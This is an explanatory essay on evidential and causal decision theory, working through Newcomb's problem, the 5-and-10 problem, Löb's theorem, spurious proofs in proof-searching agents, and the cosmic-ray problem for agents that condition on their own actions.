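# Evidential and causal decision theory on the 5-and-10 problem and other self-referential decisions

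## What are the two theories, and what is the 5-and-10 problem?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is unsure what each would lead to. Its two best-known rules are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Roughly, an agent following EDT takes the action it would be happiest to learn it was going to take, and an agent following CDT takes the action it expects to bring about the best results. The two rules recommend the same action in most choices. They differ when the choice is evidence about something it does not influence, and philosophers have argued about such cases since Robert Nozick published the most famous one, Newcomb's problem, in 1969.

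The 5-and-10 problem is newer and looks trivial. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, so it should take the $10. The difficulty arises when the agent is a computer program that knows its own code and can therefore work out what it will do before acting. Several respectable methods for working out what it would get if it took the other bill then fail, and some lead the agent to take the $5.

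### Two ways to work out an expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. EDT and CDT are both rules for maximising expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to use as weights.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to ignore that she is more likely to pass if she studies.

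The natural fix is to use conditional probability. The probability of a state S conditional on an action A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A). For example, P(pass | study) is the share of the probability the student gives to studying that falls on cases where she also passes. The division is defined only if P(A) is above zero, which isn't a concern in the exam example.

In the textbook's example, the student puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

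This calculation is EDT at work. Stated generally, EDT is the rule of choosing the action a with the highest value of

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and u(o) is the utility of each. The quantity on the left is the action's *evidential expectation*.

Nothing in the formula mentions causes. The student would get exactly the same numbers if studying did nothing for her marks and were merely a habit of people who pass anyway. Causal decision theorists think this is a serious defect, and they build the missing distinction into the sum. In David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays it out, the agent first lists hypotheses K about how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. CDT is then the rule of choosing the action with the highest value of

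Σ P(K) u(a, K),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses K and u(a, K) is the utility of doing a if K is true. The action a does not appear in P(K). Whatever the agent contemplates doing, the weights on the hypotheses stay put, because it has no influence over which of them is true.

The student can do her sum this way too and get the same results as before. Suppose she gives 20% to the hypothesis that she would pass regardless, 70% to passing only if she studied, and 10% to failing regardless. If she studies, she passes under the first two hypotheses and fails under the third, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. If she doesn't, she passes only under the first, which gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

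According to *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), EDT and CDT agree in settings, such as ordinary choices, where events correlate with the agent's action exactly when the action causes them. Leonard Savage's classic 1954 treatment covers only decisions in which the options do not affect the probabilities of the states. EDT and CDT recommend the same options in those decisions too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

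CDT can also be written using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow running from each cause to its effects. Later arguments about self-prediction rely on this version. An *intervention* sets one node, or item in the graph, by hand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how to do this for an agent's action. The node that represents the action is cut off from its causes and set to a, and the change is then followed forward through the graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(a). A barometer shows why the links to the causes are cut. Seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down with a finger is not, because the finger has replaced the weather as the cause of the needle's position.

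Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, accordingly writes the expected utility of an action under CDT as

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) u(o).

This is the action's *causal expectation*, and its formula differs from the evidential one only by the "do". The versions of CDT differ in some respects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions, and philosophers have also compared them in unusual cases that don't.

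Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervening with an example very close to the 5-and-10 problem. A rational agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditioning on an action means asking what else is likely to be true given that she took it. An unusual action can be evidence of unusual circumstances, so if she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Intervening means supposing that she takes the $1 while everything else stays the same, which would leave her $99 poorer than taking the $100.

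### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in the past has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

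| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT calculates the expected utility of each action, here in dollars, conditional on taking it. If she takes one box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it, so her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that too, so her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these prizes, she would do so even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

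CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as something the choice cannot influence. If p is the probability that the box contains the million, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of p, regardless of how accurate the predictor is.

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Those who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a good reply from the other side. Suppose a friend who helped to prepare the boxes has seen what is in the opaque one and can signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full,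 so an agent who takes one box ignores what they know a fully informed well-wisher would advise. Two-boxers also reply that taking one box no more makes people rich than buying a business-class ticket does, even though people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy. The standard defence of taking both boxes adds that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is fair because the predictor pays people for what they predictably do, whatever reasoning they use. To get the million, an agent only needs to be someone who predictably takes one box.

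David Lewis, who argued for the causal side, accused the noncausal theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". The charge is more persuasive in medical versions of the problem. Suppose that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook's example, smoking is worth 1, cancer costs 10, and the probability of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining. The evidential expectation of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so EDT recommends abstaining, though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

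Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire, which is already evidence that she has the gene. Once she has taken the desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT allows her to smoke. Critics doubt that real agents always know their own motives well enough for this to work. Still, the defence shows that EDT's advice depends on how much the agent knows about herself. Self-knowledge helps in this case, but in the 5-and-10 problem the agent has so much of it that it causes the trouble.

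### The $5 and the $10

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the 5-and-10 problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent can take either a five dollar bill or a ten dollar bill, and in this situation it cares only about how much money it gets.

Ordinary decision theory handles this easily because it treats the agent as outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, work out what each button would do, and press the best one. He never has to ask which button he will press, because he isn't in the game. An agent inside its world has no such function, because its choice is a fact about that world, just as the position of the bills is.

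This can be stated exactly with two short programs. The agent, A, returns either 5 or 10. The universe, U, runs A and returns the same number, which is the agent's payoff. A has the full text of both programs. (A program can contain a description of its own code by a standard trick called quining.) Both programs are deterministic, so A's output is already settled, like the thousandth digit of pi, and A can try to deduce it. But to choose well, A has to compare what U returns if A returns 5 with what U returns if A returns 10, and one of those two things will never happen. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it can mean to speak of the actions that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world "could have taken".

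The same issue arises for agents that learn using probability instead of proofs. The usual ideal model of a learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment but is not itself part of any of them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and notes that people had usually assumed, without proof, that this most direct approach fails. A learner that models itself must settle how to treat its actions as data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes two options, which correspond to the two decision theories. Under the evidential option, the agent's own action counts as evidence about which universe it is in, while under the causal option only its observations count.

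An agent that is certain of its choice cannot condition on taking the other option. If it knows that it will take the $5, then P(take $10) = 0, so the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logic instead of probability meets a different obstacle, which comes from how logicians read the word "if". The *material conditional* "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Mathematics relies on this counterintuitive rule to state general laws. For example, "if a number is divisible by 4, then it is even" is supposed to hold for all whole numbers, including 3, so "if 3 is divisible by 4, then 3 is even" has to count as true. Logicians call a conditional *vacuously true* when it is true only because its first half is false.

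When the agent will in fact take the $5, "I take the $10" is false. On this reading of "if", "if I take the $10, I get $10" is then true, but so is the same sentence with $0 or any other sum. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a technical note from a 2013 workshop, describes how this affects an agent that looks for one such conditional for each action and then takes the action with the highest number. The agent could prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 1, and therefore take the $5, which makes the second conditional true. This is consistent, and the logic is sound. Explaining how an agent could find such a proof before it acts requires a result called Löb's theorem.

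The problem takes two forms when an agent knows it won't take an action. In probability, the action's value is 0/0, which is undefined. In logic, every claim about the action's value is vacuously true, including the claim that the action is worthless.

The 5-and-10 problem is deliberately trivial. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about whether to take one box or two, so they also disagree about whether a theory that recommends either choice has failed. Here, nobody thinks the agent should take the $5. There is also no predictor or gene to argue about, and no uncertainty about what the bills are worth. Since everything about the world is known, a mistake can only come from the agent's reasoning about itself.

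Demski and Garrabrant say explicitly that they are not predicting that machines will get stuck by deducing their own behaviour. They use the case because it exposes a gap in the account of what it means to weigh an action one won't take. They also consider whether the puzzle is an artefact. Whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and marked where the agent fits in, which makes the right answers about untaken actions look easy. The agent inside the problem doesn't start with that separation. People somehow manage anyway. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may, if pressed about the $5, say something absurd like "I'd have to be blind!", but the absurdity is harmless because it still makes the $5 look bad. A formal agent can have equally absurd expectations about taking the $10, and these can lead it to take the $5 instead.

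Further thought may not help the agent, because it may hold a *self-confirming belief*, a belief about its own choice that leads it to make that choice. An agent that is sure it will take the $5 may, because of that certainty, have no sensible estimate of what taking the $10 would bring, and so take the $5.

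## How can valid reasoning lead an agent to take the $5?

Vacuous truth explains why an agent that takes the $5 never encounters a fact that contradicts its proof that the $10 is worthless, but not how the agent could find that proof. Before it has chosen, it seems to have no grounds for ruling out the $10, and it can't assume the conclusion it is trying to reach. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how it can find the proof. The agents that make this mistake belong to a family that began as an attempt to explain how a deterministic program can have options.

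### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) asked how a program could consider several actions when it can perform only one. Slepnev's answer built on updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal by Wei Dai in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a program and asks what would follow from each possible output, everywhere that program runs.

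Slepnev's agent has its own source code and the source code of the world program that contains it. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of sentences of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". It then returns the action with the largest u it has found.

He tried the agent on Newcomb's problem. The world program runs the agent's code twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to work out the payment. Short proofs show that taking both boxes implies a payoff of $1,000 and that taking one implies $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box. The proofs don't depend on how the agent works, because both runs return the same answer, whatever that answer is.

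Slepnev knew that most of these conditionals would have false premises. He argued that the one the agent acts on must still be correct, because the agent makes its premise true by acting. Suppose the agent proved that some action has an absurdly high payoff, using the fact that it won't take that action. It would then take the action, making the premise true and the conclusion about the payoff false, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

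This rules out figures that are too high, but the figures for rejected actions could still be too low, as the first comment under the post pointed out. If the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000, it will take action 2 and get 1,000, but nothing has shown that action 1 would have yielded 5. The commenter didn't expect this to mislead an agent that relies on proofs, and worried more about one that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. In a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else, a malicious probability function could give 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and 99% to "action 2 yields 5". The agent would take action 2 and both statements would turn out true, so checking the function for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem.

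Another commenter gave a reason to think that Slepnev's own agent is safe in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent could prove both that taking two boxes yields $1,000 and that doing so yields $0. Both can be true only if it doesn't take two boxes, so it could also prove that taking two boxes yields a billion dollars. It would then take them, which is a contradiction. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent can prove only the correct figure for each action. The argument is good, but it works only if the proofs of the correct figures fit within the agent's length limit and the agent compares every figure it finds instead of stopping at the first convincing proof.

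### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs have numerical codes, so PA can express claims about them. The sentence □P states, in the language of arithmetic, that some number is the code of a PA proof of P. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) distinguishes □P, which can appear inside a PA proof, from the claim that PA proves P, which people make about PA from outside.

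A proof of P ought to guarantee that P is true, so one might expect PA to prove □P → P for every sentence P. Löb's theorem shows that it does so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproved. If someone showed in PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", that alone would prove the conjecture.

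The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. A method that goes back to Kurt Gödel lets us construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". In symbols, PA proves L ↔ (□L → P).

1. Suppose that PA proves L. Then it also proves the equivalent sentence □L → P.
2. If PA proves L, it can also check that proof, so it proves □L.
3. From □L → P and □L, PA proves P. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves simple enough to carry out within PA, so PA proves □L → □P.
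4. By the hypothesis of the theorem, PA proves □P → P. Joining this to step 3, PA proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
6. PA therefore proves □L as well, and from step 4 it proves P.

Only step 4 uses the hypothesis. Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the statement that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is also why Slepnev's agent can't use the argument for its own safety to predict its choice in Newcomb's problem. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, which the agent can't prove.

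### The proof, line by line

The two programs in Demski and Garrabrant are simpler than Slepnev's. In outline, they are:

```
A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences like
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
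```

The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 is better. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. One would expect the search to fail, since taking the $5 is obviously not better.

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". For now, we ignore the time limit on A's search.

1. The code of U shows that it returns 5 if A does. So PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, which is the first half of P.
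2. Suppose that P has a proof. A will find it, or will first find some other proof with x > y. Either way, A returns 5. PA can verify this from the code of A, so PA proves □P → A() = 5.
3. If A returns 5, then it doesn't return 10. The conditional A() = 10 → U() = 0 then has a false premise and is vacuously true. This is the second half of P.
4. Putting lines 1 and 3 together, PA proves A() = 5 → P.
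5. Putting lines 2 and 4 together, PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. A finds a proof and returns 5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and P is true. PA also proves "if A returns 10, U returns 10". This doesn't contradict P, because together they imply only that A doesn't return 10, which is true. The proof doesn't use the line of U that pays out the $10, so the agent would still take the $5 if that line paid a million dollars.

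Demski and Garrabrant call such a derivation a *spurious proof*. The agent won't discover the error by thinking longer, and because it never takes the $10, it never sees the result of taking it.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, another forum post, illustrates the fault with an agent that can drink a coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. The agent follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I will do so, and otherwise I will drink the coffee". Because a proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and the agent kills itself. Nobody would adopt that rule, since a proof that one will do something isn't a reason to do it. But A's rule has the same fault. If A can prove that it will take the $5, it can prove anything about taking the $10, including that doing so yields nothing. So the rule that it should take the $5 if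 it can prove the $5 is better also makes it take the $5 if it can prove that it will.

### What a time limit changes

Line 2 needs more care when the search has a limit. The box in Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but A only checks proofs up to some length. If every proof of P is longer than that, A won't find one, and P could be provable without A returning 5. The argument therefore needs a restricted box, □ₖP, which means that P has a proof of length at most k, and a version of Löb's theorem for that box.

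Andrew Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof systems with bounded computational resources, such as theorem provers. It was later published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Critch wanted to show how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. PA can verify this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and they do cooperate. The same self-fulfilling reasoning costs A five dollars, but here it has a good result because the provable outcome is one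 that both players want.

Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked such cooperation proofs by machine. For programs with a length limit, two copies of FairBot cooperate once the limit is high enough. How high it must be is an open problem, and Levine asks how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P, and what the explicit threshold is for one specific proof system. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly claim only that A takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. A real program with a modest computing budget need not take the $5, but giving it more time to search makes that outcome easier to reach.

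### Slepnev's example of a bad adviser

The problem's name is older than the proof. Benja Fallenstein links the name to a LessWrong discussion of timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that preceded UDT. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which Slepnev posted as cousin_it, Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Two other forum members, Vladimir Nesov and orthonormal, had asked for a precise example, and the post gave one.

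In Slepnev's example, the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 otherwise. Another program gives the agent a proof, and the agent checks that the proof is valid and that it shows some action to be best. A proof shows that action *a* is best if it establishes that taking *a* yields some amount *u* and that not taking *a* yields at most *u*. If the proof passes both checks, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides in its own way.

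Slepnev found a valid proof that makes even this cautious-seeming agent take action 1. He couldn't write the proof directly into the problem, because it has to describe what the agent does on receiving it, and a proof can't contain itself. Instead, he used a short program, Q, which goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of a statement X, then gives that proof to the agent. X is the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the world pays 5, and if it doesn't, the world pays at most 5".

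Suppose X has a proof. Then Q finds it, and the agent checks it, finds it valid and takes action 1. The world pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the other action. So if X has a proof, X is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X does have a proof. Q finds it, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

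Nesov's comment under Slepnev's post explains that Q is dangerous because it is selective. An ordinary search accepts any proof that settles the matter, but Q skips the natural proof that the other action is better and supplies only the spurious one. Because the agent acts on what Q supplies, this selectiveness is enough to make the spurious proof exist. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid arguments. This agent checks each proof for errors, but that doesn't protect it, since valid proofs can lead it to choose badly.

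Q is a contrived adviser. Slepnev's more worrying point is that a badly behaved search could arise by accident. Suppose the world must finish a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A proof that the better action yields 10 has to follow that calculation to the end. A spurious proof that favours the worse action can skip it, since it only has to show that the agent never reaches that branch. Making the calculation longer therefore lengthens the first proof but leaves the spurious one about as short as before. A programmer might reasonably tell the agent to look first at actions that probably have short proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. Slepnev adds that an agent can also be right by luck, since the same spurious proof would lead to the correct choice if the slow branch paid 0 instead of 10.

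### Does the default action rig the example?

The program A takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by including this asymmetry, which is the only thing that singles out the $5. If one swaps the two actions in the code, so that A takes the $10 if it finds a proof that the $10 is better and otherwise takes the $5, it takes the $10. This is because, by Löb's theorem, A takes whichever action its code ties to finding a proof.

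A fairer agent would accept a proof in favour of either action and follow the first one it found. In the plain 5-and-10 problem, that agent does well if it tries short proofs first, because proving that each bill yields its face value is very easy. The objection is therefore right about this example, but the general problem remains because the agent's choice now depends on the order of its search, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen later studied formally. Demski and Garrabrant point out that one can replace the universe with another that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict. The shortest proof will then bypass the hard part and be spurious, as in Slepnev's slow branch.

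A fair agent could plausibly be misled too, but the forum discussion under Slepnev's post left the proof incomplete. There, orthonormal asked whether a world could mislead an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length, and Slepnev didn't know. A commenter called gRR attempted several proofs, and Slepnev found gaps in them. In one version, the agent might find a different proof before the intended one. It was then no longer obvious that a proof of the misleading statement would make the statement true, which Löb's theorem requires. The lopsided agent A doesn't have this complication, because every proof it is willing to act on leads to the $5.

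By then Slepnev had posted a fix in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. The agent in that post also looks for proofs that it won't take a given action, and if it finds one, it takes the action. This instruction is now called the chicken rule.

### Which agents are exposed?

In the 2013 technical note, Fallenstein traced the vulnerability to a specific feature of an agent's decision rule by comparing Slepnev's agent with one that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had designed earlier that year. Their agent has a goal G and takes an action a only if it has proved a → G, that is, "if I take a, the goal is achieved".

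Spurious proofs don't mislead such an agent. It relies only on the conditional about the action it actually takes, so that conditional's premise is true. If its proof system proves only true statements, its goal G is also true. Any agent that only wants its utility to reach a fixed level, called a *satisficer*, can work this way. In the 5-and-10 problem, the goal could be "I get at least $7", which it can achieve only by taking the $10.

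To know that an action is best, a *maximiser* has to know what the others would have yielded, so it needs proofs about actions it won't take. The conditionals about those actions are the ones that can be vacuously true.

Fallenstein shows that the problem also affects agents that don't try to find the best possible action. This matters because realistic agents can rarely find that action, let alone prove that it is best. One such agent, a *meliorizer*, takes a fallback option unless it can prove within some time limit that another action yields more. This is a sensible design for an agent that would like to improve on its current plan. If its fallback is the $10, a spurious proof that the $10 yields only 1 can make it switch to the $5, just as such a proof can mislead a maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant's program A is a meliorizer.

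Satisficing only partly avoids the problem, because someone has to choose the acceptable payoff in advance, and that choice largely replaces comparing the actions. A satisficer content with $5 may take either bill. If it demands $11, it can't prove that any action reaches its goal. If it demands $7, it takes the $10, but only because whoever set that level already knew what the bills were worth.

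### Would a little uncertainty help?

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem can still arise for real agents, which are never completely sure of their situation. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can have the usual trouble when it reasons about the case in which it does.

Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to the main case and 5% to a case in which both bills are worthless forgeries. If it has the spurious proof for the main case, it values the $5 at 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and the $10 at 0.95 × 0 = 0, so it takes the $5. That makes the spurious conditional true. The agent can work this out from its own code, so it can still prove that if the conditional is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The uncertainty would lead the agent to take the $10 only if doing so were better than taking the $5 by more than $95 in the 5% case, since 0.05 × 95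 = 4.75.

In a comment on Slepnev's post, Dmytry suggested making the agent uncertain about its own action by giving it a tiny chance of changing its mind. The agent could then never prove that it won't take the $10, so the spurious proofs would fail. Dmytry added that any physical agent has some randomness of this kind anyway.

Slepnev thought this would cause trouble in problems like Newcomb's, where the predictor contains a second copy of the agent. Whoever describes the problem has to decide whether the two copies share their random slips. If they do, that person has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself. If they don't, a slip by the agent is no evidence of what the predictor's copy did, and the agent still has to work out how the two copies are logically connected, which the proofs were meant to establish. His objection doesn't show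 that randomness fails in the 5-and-10 problem itself, which has only one agent and no predictor, but it does show that the remedy gives up some of what made the proof-searching agent attractive.

### The resemblance to EDT

To evaluate taking the $10, the proof-searching agents add the premise "A returns 10" to everything they can prove about themselves and the world, and see what follows. An EDT agent does something similar with probabilities when it conditions on an action. An intervention would cut the action off from its causes, but neither of these methods does. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* accordingly treats proof search and graphical models, in which interventions are defined, as different ways to reason about logically impossible actions.

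Slepnev's agent also acts as EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. It takes one box, because the premise "I take one box" implies that the predictor's copy of the program returned the same answer. But the agent responds only to connections it can prove, so unlike EDT it ignores merely statistical links, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the gene example.

Both methods also share a weakness. The agent's code determines which action it will take, so for every other action, the added premise contradicts a fact the agent could in principle deduce.

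## What goes wrong when an agent conditions on its own action?

An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 has to divide zero by zero to value taking the $10. Two obvious repairs are to define probabilities conditional on events with probability zero, and to make sure the agent never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Either repair gives taking the $10 a value, but not necessarily a sensible one.

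### Actions with probability zero

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent who can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. They conclude that she takes it, because she cannot imagine doing anything else. This assumes that she compares only actions with a defined value. Taking the $100 has probability zero, so conditioning on it gives 0/0, which is no reason for or against taking it. On that assumption, an agent that is certain of its choice does whatever it expected to do. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that suitably extreme starting beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else it knows about the world.

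An agent that only learns from what it sees can ignore evidence it is sure it will never see, but an agent that is choosing needs an action's value in order to reject it, so it can't ignore even an action it is sure it won't take. According to Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities*, decision theory needs a probability for each state of the world conditional on every action open to the agent.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) is not an adequate account of conditional probability. Suppose a computer picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 while someone tosses a fair coin in another room. The probability that the number is exactly one half is zero, so the ratio is undefined when B is that event. Yet given that the number is exactly one half, the coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads. Hájek proposes treating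 conditional probability as basic and deriving ordinary probabilities from it, as Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had done in earlier theories.

Popper's version uses a function of two statements, read as the probability of one given the other. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) explains that the ordinary probability of a statement is then its probability given a tautology, and that such functions exist for any set of possibilities, finite or infinite. They obey a multiplication rule, which for an action a and an outcome o is

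P(o and a) = P(o | a) × P(a).

If P(a) is above zero, this rule fixes P(o | a) and gives back the familiar ratio. If P(a) is zero, both sides are zero whatever number we write for P(o | a), so the rule allows any value. For an agent that is certain it will take the $5, the value of taking the $10 is therefore arbitrary rather than undefined. The agent can believe that it would get $10 if it took the $10, but it can just as consistently believe that it would get nothing. If it believes it would get nothing, it takes the $5 and its certainty proves correct.

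An agent that knows the bill is worth $10 recognises no possible case in which it takes the $10 and gets nothing. This settles the value of taking the $10 only if there is some possible case in which the agent takes it, and for a program that has deduced that it won't, there is none. Popper's axioms then produce a probabilistic form of vacuous truth, because they give every statement probability 1 under an impossible condition. Given that it takes the $10, the agent is certain of getting $10 and equally certain of getting nothing.

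Lexicographic probability systems make it easier to see what the agent is free to believe. Such a system, which Joseph Halpern studies in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, is a sequence of ordinary probability distributions. The agent uses the first distribution that gives the condition positive probability. Halpern cites a proof by Peter Hammond that, when there are finitely many possibilities and one may condition on any of them, primitive conditional probabilities are equivalent to systems of this type. So an agent that is certain of taking the $5 also has a fallback theory to use if it turns out to be wrong. The axioms permit a fallback theory in which the $10 bill is worth $10, and also one in which taking it means that the agent has gone mad.

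Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by requiring a rational agent to give probability zero only to contradictions. Hájek points out that this conflicts with the usual account of learning, in which an agent that conditions on evidence gives it probability 1 and its denial probability 0. The requirement also wouldn't help a program that knows its own code, because if the program returns 5, "the program returns 10" contradicts the code. It could only help an agent that is unsure whether its hardware will run the code correctly.

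### The cosmic-ray problem

The standard defence of EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares call it, is that no real agent is completely certain of its choice, because a cosmic ray could always strike its brain or circuits and change what it does. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero when it conditions on one.

Soares and Fallenstein answered with an agent that will take the best action only if a cosmic ray hits it. If it took that action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. In Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, the Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a ray reverses her choice, and if she learns of this she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 means a ray has hit her and she will end up $900 poorer, so she takes the $1. Demski and Garrabrant describe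 an agent that always takes the left path because it would go right only if it were insane.

In a numerical example, an agent at a fork in the road gets 5 for going left and 10 for going right. With probability 0.001, a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. A damaged agent picks a road at random and receives that road's payoff minus 100. The agent can't tell whether it is damaged, but it knows which way healthy agents of its type go.

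Suppose that healthy agents go left. The probability of going left is then 0.999 + 0.0005 = 0.9995, and damaged agents account for 0.0005 of it. So the probability of damage given left is 0.0005/0.9995, or about 0.0005, and

E[U | left] ≈ 5 − 0.0005 × 100 = 4.95.

Only damaged agents go right, so the probability of damage given right is 1, and

E[U | right] = 10 − 100 = −90.

A healthy EDT agent therefore goes left, as we assumed. If we instead assume that healthy agents go right, the same calculation gives 10 − 0.05 = 9.95 for right and 5 − 100 = −95 for left, so they go right.

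| | If healthy agents go left | If healthy agents go right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential expectation of left | 4.95 | −95 |
| Evidential expectation of right | −90 | 9.95 |
| Causal expectation of left | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Causal expectation of right | 9.90 | 9.90 |

Both beliefs are self-confirming. The causal expectations are the same in both columns because intervening on the choice of road leaves the chance of damage at 0.001, an expected loss of 0.1 on either road. A CDT agent goes right whatever it expects healthy agents to do.

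The agent that goes left judges the evidence correctly, since agents of its type that go right are damaged and end up with −90. But this is true only because the healthy ones all reason as it does and so go left. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent has gone wrong if this reasoning is why it always goes left.

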